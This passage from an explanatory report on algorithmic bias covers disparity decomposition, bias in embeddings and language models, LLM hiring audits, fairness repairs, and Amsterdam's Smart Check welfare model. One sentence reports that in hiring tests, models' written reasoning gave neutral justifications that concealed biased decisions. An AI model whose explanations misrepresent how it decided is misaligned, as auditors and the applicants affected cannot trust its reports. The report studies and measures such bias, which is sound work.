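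If a developer deleted convictions from the inputs, the model would probably give more weight to missed court dates, which would bring back some of the gap. The contributions in the table therefore do not show the effect of deleting an input. Purging also raises a legal problem, because two defendants with identical records would get different scores if one was Black and the other white. Arnold and colleagues say the legal standing of their models is unclear, because the ordinary model risks liability for disparate impact and the purged model risks liability for using race.

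### Separating the causal paths

Computer scientists have another way to divide a gap, which starts from a diagram of causes. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, use the example of a company that ranks applicants by race, postcode, education and interview result. A simplified version, with invented numbers, has three paths:

- race → score: the company adds 1 point for the favoured group.
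- race → postcode → score: 30% more of the favoured group live in certain postcodes, and these are worth 10 points, which makes 3 points.
- race → education → score: the favoured group has half a year more schooling on average, and a year is worth 4 points, which makes 2 points.

The total effect is 6 points. The path-specific effect of a set of paths is how much the score would change if race acted only through those paths. The investigator decides which paths count as discrimination, a choice that resembles choosing a reference qualification. Wu and colleagues would count the first path as direct discrimination and the second as indirect, but would treat education as a legitimate requirement. Someone who thinks local schools discriminated would also count the third path.

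When the decision is not a simple sum, the effects along each path may not add up to the total. In the warehouse example, this method attributes 7 points to the direct path and 5 to the path through experience, but the total is 13. The remaining point comes from the two effects combined, because more men have experience and recruiters favour men most among experienced applicants.

The method requires a lot of knowledge about causes. The diagram must include every important arrow, pointing in the right direction, and every cause that affects two of the facts in it. Wu and colleagues use a program to work out the arrows from the data, but different diagrams can fit the same data equally well. They also assume that nothing in the diagram influences race. But parents pass on both race and wealth, and wealth affects where people live and how long they study. If the data leave out parents' wealth,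 its effects will appear in the diagram as effects of race. Some path effects cannot be calculated from records even with the right diagram.

An investigator examining a model does not have to guess at the arrows into the score, because they are the model's own calculations. The arrows from race to postcode and education still depend on assumptions about society.

### Who should answer for an inherited gap

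When an institution did not create a gap, how far that excuses it depends partly on whether earlier discrimination changed only people's records or also reduced their skills. If only their records changed, the institution is turning away people who can do the job, and it could find a better way to measure ability. Duke Power, for example, had not caused the racial gap in schooling behind *Griggs*, but it chose to require a high school diploma. If earlier discrimination reduced people's skills, making up for it places a burden on the institution, and whoever denied them the training bears more of the responsibility.

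A later institution can sometimes encourage others to provide that training. Bohren and colleagues cite research on French chess, where Frenchwomen's play improved after a rule required teams to include women, presumably because clubs had a reason to train them.

In Michigan, one agency employs both the screeners and the investigators, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for the whole gap. Baron and colleagues calculated that, if an algorithm recommended placements, the agency could remove the investigators' part of the gap by lowering the algorithm's risk threshold for placing white children by about 4%. Making up for the screeners' part as well would require lowering it another 2%. But investigators would then treat Black and white children at the same risk differently to compensate for the screeners, and fixing the screening would be simpler. The teachers and police officers who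 call the hotline may also discriminate, but the study leaves out callers' decisions because most callers do not work for the agency.

Corrections based on group averages can also be unfair to individuals. In the earlier example, purging subtracts 0.4 convictions from every Black defendant's record, even if the police always treated that person fairly, and it does too little for someone with several unjust convictions. Leaving the records alone is also unfair to the person with unjust convictions. Where a court or company can check individual records, correcting the wrong ones is better than adjusting all of them.

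The warehouse company is responsible for the 8 points of direct discrimination in its invitations. It did not cause the difference in experience behind the other 5 points, but it decides how much experience counts. It could check whether people who have supervised before make better supervisors. If they don't, the company is turning women away because of other employers' discrimination without getting better supervisors in return.

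## Finding inherited bias in text models and language models

The bail model had twelve inputs, few enough for an investigator to check one at a time. CVs and reference letters aren't divided into separate inputs like these. To use them in a model, a developer usually runs a program that turns each document into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists. No single number stands for experience or gender, but combinations of numbers can reveal both. An investigator therefore can't scan the list for a suspicious input and has to run experiments to find out what it reveals.

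### Gender in an embedding

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, ran such an experiment on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Each application included a CV, transcripts, essays and three reference letters, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then biased them by adding about b points to each man's score and subtracting about b from each woman's. They trained models on the biased scores and compared the results with the original scores.

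The models' inputs were mostly embeddings, about 1,000 numbers per applicant, and left out gender and other explicit demographic fields. A simple model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, where random guessing would give 50%.

To measure each trained model's bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of every application. They changed names, pronouns, titles, words such as "daughter" and "waitress", and fraternity and sorority memberships. A model's bias is its average score for the male versions minus its average score for the female versions.

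Let π be the probability, judged from the embedding, that an applicant is a man. The best estimate of the points added to that applicant's score is then

b × π − b × (1 − π) = 2bπ − b.

Switching an application from the female to the male version raised π by 0.91 on average, so

model's bias = baseline bias + 2b × 0.91,

where the baseline is the bias of a model trained on the original scores. With b = 1, the biased labels add 1.82 points on the 4-to-20 scale, which is 91% of the 2-point gap that the researchers had put into the scores. With b = 2.5, a programme that admitted the model's top fifth would take almost no women.

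The baseline was −0.64 points (plus or minus 0.56), a bias in favour of women. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings miss some qualities that officers value and that are more common among the women who applied, so the model uses gender as a stand-in for them. If b were 0.35, the labels would add 0.64 points in favour of men, cancelling the baseline bias. An auditor who swapped genders would then find no bias, even though the labels put women 0.7 points too low relative to men.

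### Four ways to limit what a model inherits

Isley and colleagues compared four remedies for gender bias, including the following three. Redaction replaces names, pronouns and other signs of gender with neutral words before the embedding is computed. Orthogonalisation adjusts the embedding so that none of its numbers correlates with gender. Marginalisation scores the male and female versions of an application and averages the two scores.

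The fourth remedy replaces the prediction model's embeddings with scores based on what the officers look for. With the officers' help, the researchers drew up a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular subjects, years of work in each sector and the strength of a referee's endorsement. A language model then scored every application on these measures.

| Inputs | Bias when genders are swapped | Top fifth of applicants, by model score |
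|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | Grows with b | Fewer women and lower original scores as b grows |
| Redacted embeddings | Zero by design | Fewer women and lower original scores than with the rubric |
| Orthogonalised embeddings | Moderate | Lower original scores than with the rubric |
| Marginalised predictions | Zero by design | Substantially fewer women and lower original scores than with the rubric |
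| Rubric | About zero | Best gender balance and highest original scores |

Redaction passes the swap test automatically because both versions of an application become the same text. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted embeddings with an AUC of 81.3%. Suppose the probability π that the applicant is a man is 80% for one redacted application and 20% for another. With b = 1, the expression 2bπ − b adds 0.6 points to the first and subtracts 0.6 from the second, a difference the swap test cannot detect.

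Orthogonalisation pushes the share of women selected towards their share of applicants, which penalises women if they are better qualified on average. Marginalisation has a similar effect here. The original bias in favour of women seems to have made up for qualities missing from the embeddings, so removing it gave women less credit than they had earned.

Gender was much harder to predict from the rubric, with an AUC of 61.7%. A model given both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores better and the original scores worse, as expected from the rule for dropping doubtful inputs.

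The comparison favours the rubric somewhat, because the researchers built it from the same scoring guide that the officers had used for the "true" scores. A second test partly addresses this problem by using students' first-year grades in quantitative courses as the true outcome. The students selected with the rubric were again stronger than those selected with the embeddings, though these grades exist only for people who enrolled.

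The rubric failed when the researchers changed the kind of bias. They raised the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. A rubric can exclude irrelevant signs of gender, but it can't correct the weight that biased labels give to a relevant fact it records, such as what people studied, so the model learned to reward those subjects. The model still showed almost no bias when the researchers swapped genders, and it selected more women than the embedding model did. But the quality of its selections fell as the bias in the scores grew, eventually below the embedding model's.

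### Amazon's hiring tool

For *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) interviewed five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of CVs, most of which came from men. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

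Amazon made the models neutral to these terms but could not be sure they would not use other terms in the same way. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Bias in the old hiring data is the usual explanation, but Isley and colleagues point out that a model could also learn the same penalty from fair decisions if its inputs left out something relevant to the job that differed between men and women. In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and every woman's CV contains the word "women's". Recruiters see the results of a coding test, but the model does not.

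| | Fair recruiters | Biased recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the test | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Women who passed the test | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Invited, among men who passed | 50% | 58% |
| Invited, among women who passed | 50% | 42% |
| Invited, among people who failed | 10% | 10% |
| Men invited overall | 34% | 34% |
| Women invited overall | 26% | 26% |

In both cases the model learns an 8-point penalty for the word "women's", so testing the model cannot show which kind of recruiter it learned from. The penalty is harmful either way, because a woman who passed the test gets a lower score than a man who passed.

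Retraining the model with the missing information would separate the two explanations. With test results among the inputs, the penalty would disappear if the recruiters were fair, whereas biased recruiters would leave a 16-point gap among people who passed. Isley and colleagues did something similar with the master's applications. Models that included the rubric measures had virtually no bias, and after adjustment for those measures, men's and women's original scores differed by 0.17 points, small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the baseline bias came from missing information.

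This check can mislead because the added fact may be a bad control, for example if earlier employers trained more men to code. A company can test the labels more directly by giving recruiters the same CVs and test results with and without the word "women's". If the recruiters rate both versions alike, missing information becomes the more likely explanation, provided that recruiters have not changed since the old decisions. Dastin reports no such test at Amazon and does not specify the label that the models learned, so the public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

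### A news classifier with old categories

Labels can also become misleading because language and attitudes change. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) examined a program that assigns topics to news stories. It learned from *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007. One of its topics was "blacks", a label on 22,332 of those articles. The program also used word embeddings from Google News, so old associations could have come from the articles or the embeddings.

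To find out which words the program had learned to associate with this topic, the researchers used LIME, a method that makes many small changes to a text and estimates how much each word affects the score. They applied it to 20 articles from each of four collections, with 1,000 altered versions of each article. "Racial" and "racism" raised the score, but so did "minorities", "Hispanic" and "women". The highest-scoring stories from national news outlets in 2023 were largely about police, courts and discrimination. Stories from outlets that serve Black readers tended to get lower scores, even among those the program assigned to the topic.

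The researchers then tried recent stories, using a score of 0.2 as the cut-off for assigning the topic. A Fox News story about discrimination against Asian Americans during the pandemic scored 0.35, mainly because it contained the word "racism", while a CNN story on the same subject scored 0.04. Three of four stories about Black Lives Matter scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The fourth, which mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", scored 0.02.

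Savage (2025), *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, a summary for general readers, presents the missed "BLM" stories as a pattern, but the study tested only one such story. The researchers also chose the recent stories by hand, looking for likely errors. The study therefore shows that old categories can fail on new text, but not how often they do. An employer with ten years of CVs could check for the same problem by testing its model separately on older and newer applications.

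### What language models learn from old text

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can judge a CV without any training on the employer's files, so any bias it has then comes from elsewhere. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text (pre-training). In post-training, they train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's choices between answers.

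Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied when stereotypes appear during training. They tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training, using pairs of sentences such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, the preference for the stereotyped sentence rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training and changed little overall after that.

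The researchers also measured how strongly the training text linked each group to each trait. For a group word u and a trait word v, a standard measure is

PMI(u, v) = log [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))],

which is positive when the two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly where the text linked the group more closely to the stereotyped word than to the alternative. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports a similar correlation for occupations. The proportions of men and women in each occupation in OLMo 7B's output closely followed those in its pre-training text.

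These correlations support the idea that models learn stereotypes from old text, but removing the stereotypes by editing the text is not easy. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from Reddit. Without it, the models' gender preferences were closer to neutral on both of the tests used, but their preferences about race moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

Post-training can also change a bias in ways that word counts do not explain. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. Compared with the pre-trained version, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 3.14 times as high at the end of training. If the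 pre-trained version had written about women in 50% of its stories, the final version would have done so in 76%. The fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and most of the occupations appeared there mainly with men. Part of the increase after supervised fine-tuning may come from the instructions, because the pre-trained version needed different wording.

### Bias from human raters

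The people who choose between answers during post-training are another source of labels. Developers often use their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers so that

P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ converts their difference into a probability. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If raters share a prejudice, the scores can absorb it, and good agreement between raters would not reveal it.

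*BA-DPO* (2026) tested whether models learn bias from raters' choices, using 60 simulated raters with known biases who judged answers signed with names that suggested a gender or race. Models trained with a common method, which learns directly from such choices without a separate reward model, absorbed the bias in every setting. Comparable evidence about real raters is lacking, and *BA-DPO* reports no known public dataset that both identifies the raters and marks the answers by gender or race. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions might distort paid raters' judgments, and it too describes the distortion only as plausible and testable.

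Researchers have found biases in finished reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. These biases may have come from old text rather than from the raters, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from such text.

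*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that one reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the question described a white or male person. A fixed bonus like this would have no effect under a widely used training method that compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. But if a reward model favours, say, a warm reply for one group and a direct list for another, the language model will learn to answer the two groups differently. In the paper's experiments, standard training improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

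### Correspondence experiments on language models

An investigator can test a language model in much the same way as a human recruiter, without deceiving anyone or waiting for replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models as follows:

1. Collect real job advertisements. They used 6,006 for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each advertisement, create four pairs of applicants who are identical except for a typically Black or white name.
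3. Show the model one applicant at a time, with the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. Control the randomness in the model's answers. Gao and colleagues set each model to give its most likely answer. Another option is to ask many times and average.
5. Count the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned "yes" for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants and none significantly favoured white applicants.

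Other experiments have used different tasks and found gaps in different directions.

| Study | Model | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Interview | Favoured white applicants by 2.12 points and men by 1.92 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Interview | Favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | Interview | Favoured women by 5.80 points; no clear racial gap |
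| Gao and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Interview | No clear gap by race or gender |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Interview, with realistic details | Favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 points |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | Salary estimate | 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |
| Bone and colleagues | Ten open models after post-training | Choice between two applicants | Favoured younger applicants by 1.2 to 12.7 points |

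Studies disagree partly because they give models different tasks. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked language models to estimate salaries. The DeepSeek model it tested gave men higher estimates, while Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. A company that tested only one of these decisions could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

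The measured bias also depends on how a test signals gender. Keita and colleagues' male versions contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When both versions used the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in only four of eight tests. Where the effect was clear, it made up about a third to three-fifths of the full gap.

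In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models that seemed fair with a short prompt developed gaps between groups when the prompt also included a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. Gaps also appeared when the only sign of race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias, so an auditor should compare decisions rather than rely on the explanations.

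### Tracing a gap to its source

Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods reversed the racial bias that models had learned from old text. Their evidence for a change between model generations is weak, because only one of their models dates from 2023. The effect of training methods is also hard to separate from everything else that changed between models.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides a better test of post-training's effects because it compares ten models before and after post-training, using the same choices between applicants for 76 occupations. On average, post-training shifted decisions slightly towards Black applicants, but two models accounted for nearly all of this shift. The effect on age was more consistent. Post-training lowered the rate at which models chose older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and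 the rate fell in eight of the ten models. Saved versions of one model suggest that supervised fine-tuning caused the drop. That stage also made the model better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so the age bias may be a side effect of otherwise useful training.

Comparing a model at different stages of training can show when a bias appeared, but not whose decisions caused it. A shift during fine-tuning could come from the people or the other model that wrote the example answers, or from a change in how the model uses associations it learned earlier. The finished model's answers are even less informative. Its training text may contain prejudice that later training offset, even if the model treats Black and white applicants alike. A model that favours Black applicants does not mean that employers did so in the past.

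An employer that trains a language model on its own files can at least separate its own contribution to a gap from the vendor's. Suppose the warehouse company tests a model on matched CVs before and after training it on the recruiters' decisions. If the gap moves from 1 point in favour of women to 6 points in favour of men, the training shifted it 7 points towards men. As with Amazon's tool, either prejudiced recruiters or missing information could explain that shift, so the company still has to test its recruiters.

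## Choosing a repair and comparing it with human decisions

Suppose the warehouse company tests its recruiters and finds that they mark women down. It could retrain the recruiters, replace the old labels, constrain the model, change what it asks of a supervisor, or abandon the model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that developers have many fairness methods but no guidelines on which to try first. The company can narrow its options by identifying where the bias came from.

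| Finding | Response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing, such as cost instead of need | Change the target | The new target may be biased too |
| Prejudiced people produced the label | Collect new labels, or repair the old ones | A repair has to guess which labels are wrong |
| An input makes one group look worse than it is | Correct the input, drop it or purge it | Other inputs may bring the gap back |
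| Outcomes are missing for people whom staff refused | Approve a few of them at random | Bad loans or bad hires |
| Current staff treat matched cases differently | Retrain or discipline staff, or change who decides | Training alone may change little |
| A requirement passes on an earlier gap and does not predict performance | Change the requirement | The institution may need a new way to judge ability |
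| No trustworthy label exists, or wrong decisions would do more harm than the system prevents | Do not build the system | The human process continues, with its own bias |

The warehouse company needs two of these responses. It needs new labels because retraining recruiters won't correct the files they have already marked, and it needs retraining because those recruiters will interview more women next week.

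Sometimes the repair has little to do with a model. Gore-Langton (October 2026) reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV found its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. If an inquiry finds the same gap among people who broke the same rules, the agency will have to change how its staff set fines.

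Amnesty International wants governments to apply the last row of the table as a general rule for risk profiling. It is calling for a ban on risk profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Fairness researcher Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds the question of a ban difficult and argues that preventing discrimination requires addressing its deeper causes instead of optimising a model afterwards.

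### Reproduce a disparity or counteract it

People agree that errors in the records should be corrected once found. It is harder to decide what to do when the records accurately show an unjust difference. For example, if earlier employers trained mostly men, the women who apply to the warehouse company may really be less ready to run a shift, and people disagree about whether the company's model should reflect that.

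*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of this disagreement to two assumptions about data. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that records reflect people's real qualities fairly well. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in the qualities that ought to matter, so any gap in the records comes from bad measurement or injustice. A system that treats people with similar records alike is fair under the first assumption but discriminates under the second, which requires a fair system to even out the differences between groups. Data alone cannot settle which assumption is right, because nobody observes the real qualities directly.

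Reproducing accurate disparities is easiest to justify when a wrong prediction hurts the person it was meant to help, as when a borrower gets a loan they cannot repay and ends up worse off. Accurate disparities can also favour the disadvantaged group. The Black patients in the health-cost study were sicker on average, so enrolling equal shares of Black and white patients would have given Black patients too few places.

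*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues for counteracting disparities. It calls a fairness measure "bias-preserving" if a model that reproduces its labels perfectly will always pass it. Equal error rates are an example. If recruiters invited 40% of men and 20% of women, a model that copied every decision would pass because it would make no errors for either group. The same model would fail demographic parity, which the paper calls "bias-transforming". The paper argues that EU equality law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination, so anyone who uses a bias-preserving measure should have to justify keeping the status quo.

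This is a good argument against treating equal error rates as neutral, but it does not show that equal selection rates are always the right goal. The paper favours comparisons that allow for legitimate differences between applicants. The right goal depends largely on what the decision gives people. A first job or a training place supplies the experience that earlier employers withheld, so counteracting the gap in those decisions can shrink it later. Giving a large loan to someone who will probably default does not have that effect.

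### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

Developers often assume that a fairness constraint makes a model less accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that it can do the opposite when the labels are biased. Their main result concerns equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = men) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = women).

In this invented example, 800 men and 200 women apply for a job. Half of each group have strong CVs. Of the people with strong CVs, 80% are suitable, compared with 20% of the rest. Recruiters correctly label all the men but mark half of the suitable women, chosen at random, as unsuitable.

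| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong CV: suitable | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 |
| Strong CV: labelled suitable | 320 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| Weak CV: suitable | 80 of 400 | 20 of 100 |
| Weak CV: labelled suitable | 80 of 400 | 10 of 100 |

Most women with strong CVs now have a negative label, so a model that minimises errors on these labels will recommend no women. Equal opportunity rules that out, and the best model that satisfies it recommends everyone with a strong CV.

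| Model | Recommends | Errors on recorded labels | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Men with strong CVs | 210 | 260 |
| Equal opportunity | Everyone with a strong CV | 230 | 200 |

The constrained model is better, although it scores worse against the company's records. It works because the recruiters' mistakes were random among suitable women, so the 50 women they labeled suitable are still typical of suitable women. Of these 50, 80% have strong CVs, the same share as for men.

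A developer who required equalised odds, a stricter constraint, would reject the best model available here. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, but on the recorded labels the correct model's rate is 40% (60/150) for women and 20% (80/400) for men.

Blum and Stangl's proof assumes that the same share of each group is suitable, that suitability is equally predictable in both, and that data are unlimited. The group with correct labels must also be large enough. In the example, if women outnumbered men by more than three to one, the constrained model would make fewer recorded errors by rejecting everybody. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions. The extended result still requires the most accurate model to be fair on the true data and the bias to stay within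 certain limits.

The constraint can increase true errors when the recruiters' mistakes are not random. Suppose they wrongly reject 20 of the 80 suitable women with strong CVs and none of those with weak ones. A model without the constraint still recommends all the women with strong CVs, because 60 of the 100 have a positive label, and it makes 40 true errors among women. On the recorded labels, though, its true positive rate is 60/80, or 75%, for women and 80% for men. The way to close that gap that adds the fewest errors on those labels is to recommend 20 women with weak CVs as well. Only 4 of them are suitable, so true errors among women rise to 52.

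Parikh and colleagues give a similar warning, based on their altered face outlines, that an intervention that closes the gap measured on biased labels could widen the real one. A developer considering a constraint should first relabel a sample of rejected women and check whether the mistakes are spread evenly across strong and weak CVs. If the mistakes are concentrated in one kind of CV, new labels are a safer repair than the constraint.

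### Using race to correct for race

Many corrections require data on each person's group, which can create legal problems. Adjusting the inputs by race, for example, replaces the risk of a disparate-impact claim with the risk of an intentional-discrimination claim.

Arnold and colleagues describe another method, which can avoid giving different scores to people with identical records. The developer chooses the model's weights so that the contributions of all the inputs to the racial gap cancel out:

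Σₖ Γₖ × βₖ = 0.

If race is not itself an input, the developer uses it only in training, and everyone then gets a score from the same formula. But the formula can have strange weights. In the earlier example with two inputs, Black defendants had on average 0.4 more convictions and 0.2 more missed court dates than equally risky white defendants. If each missed date adds 0.05 to the score, each conviction has to subtract 0.025 to cancel the difference, so a defendant could lower their risk score by being convicted again. With more inputs the weights may be less strange, but if nearly every input has a gap in the same direction, some still have to lower the score when they should raise it.

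In US hiring, adjusting the final score is the legally riskiest correction. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from altering employment test results, or setting different pass marks, by race or sex. Training the model on a better target or new labels requires no such adjustment. An employer may still use data on race to check the results, but the model gives identical applications the same score.

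### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. Caseworkers look for irregularities and can send an application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished *MIT Technology Review* investigation, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

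The model used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each input affects the score. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy".

The label came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the same investigation, identifies two problems with the label. The city admitted the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The files also covered only people staff had chosen to investigate, so over half had a positive label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

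Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned the totals. These are the results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

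The model appears harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the second, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. But the figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. And if caseworkers' choices or judgments had produced the difference between 47% and 60%, all the measures except the first would be distorted.

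### A model and its caseworkers, biased in opposite directions

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few institutions do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

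Bias reversal, described earlier for police searches, could explain why the model and the caseworkers were biased in opposite directions. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants and women to investigators on weaker grounds, those investigations would find errors less often, and a model trained on the results would rate both groups as lower risk. The published totals are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

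The city responded by reweighting the training data. The standard formula gives each combination of group and label the weight

P(A) × P(Y) / P(A, Y).

Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have a positive label. Positive cases get a weight of 1.25 if Western and 0.83 if non-Western, and negative cases get 0.83 if Western and 1.25 if non-Western. Both groups then have a weighted positive rate of 50%. Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction. Reweighting in this way assumes that the true positive rate is the same in both groups, and it leaves every individual label unchanged, including any that are wrong.

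On the earlier applications, reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, objected that a model fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had already asked the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

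### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying cases that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from files in which most people had a positive label, which made a cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix. The reversed biases are harder to explain. The city had reweighted by nationality only, and the reweighted model had still been biased against men in the earlier test, so something besides the weights probably changed. Part of the reversal may also have been chance. If the pilot covered equal numbers of men and women and the model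 wrongly flagged 14% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 17% of the women, a gap of 3 points with a standard error of nearly 2 points.

Accounts of the pilot disagree about what human reviewers did. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes an enforcement employee checking each application that the model flagged. That check could catch a wrong flag but could not show whom caseworkers would have flagged on their own. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still carries its pre-pilot claims that the model was more accurate than staff and treated most groups more equally.

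Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Project staff had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It abandoned the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

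Stopping Smart Check was reasonable on this evidence, since the model had failed at both its main task and fairness. But stopping sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called stopping "a bit like no decision".

Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a more promising next step. The city planned to add random checks to those that staff start because something looks suspicious, and to compare the two to see whether bias plays a role. Random checks would show how common errors are in each group, which neither the old investigations nor the model could do. They would also provide much better labels for any future model.

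### Testing people and models together

Smart Check was meant to advise staff, and most systems of this kind leave the final decision to a person. A test of the model alone therefore doesn't show what will happen to applicants. An organisation can test the joint process as follows:

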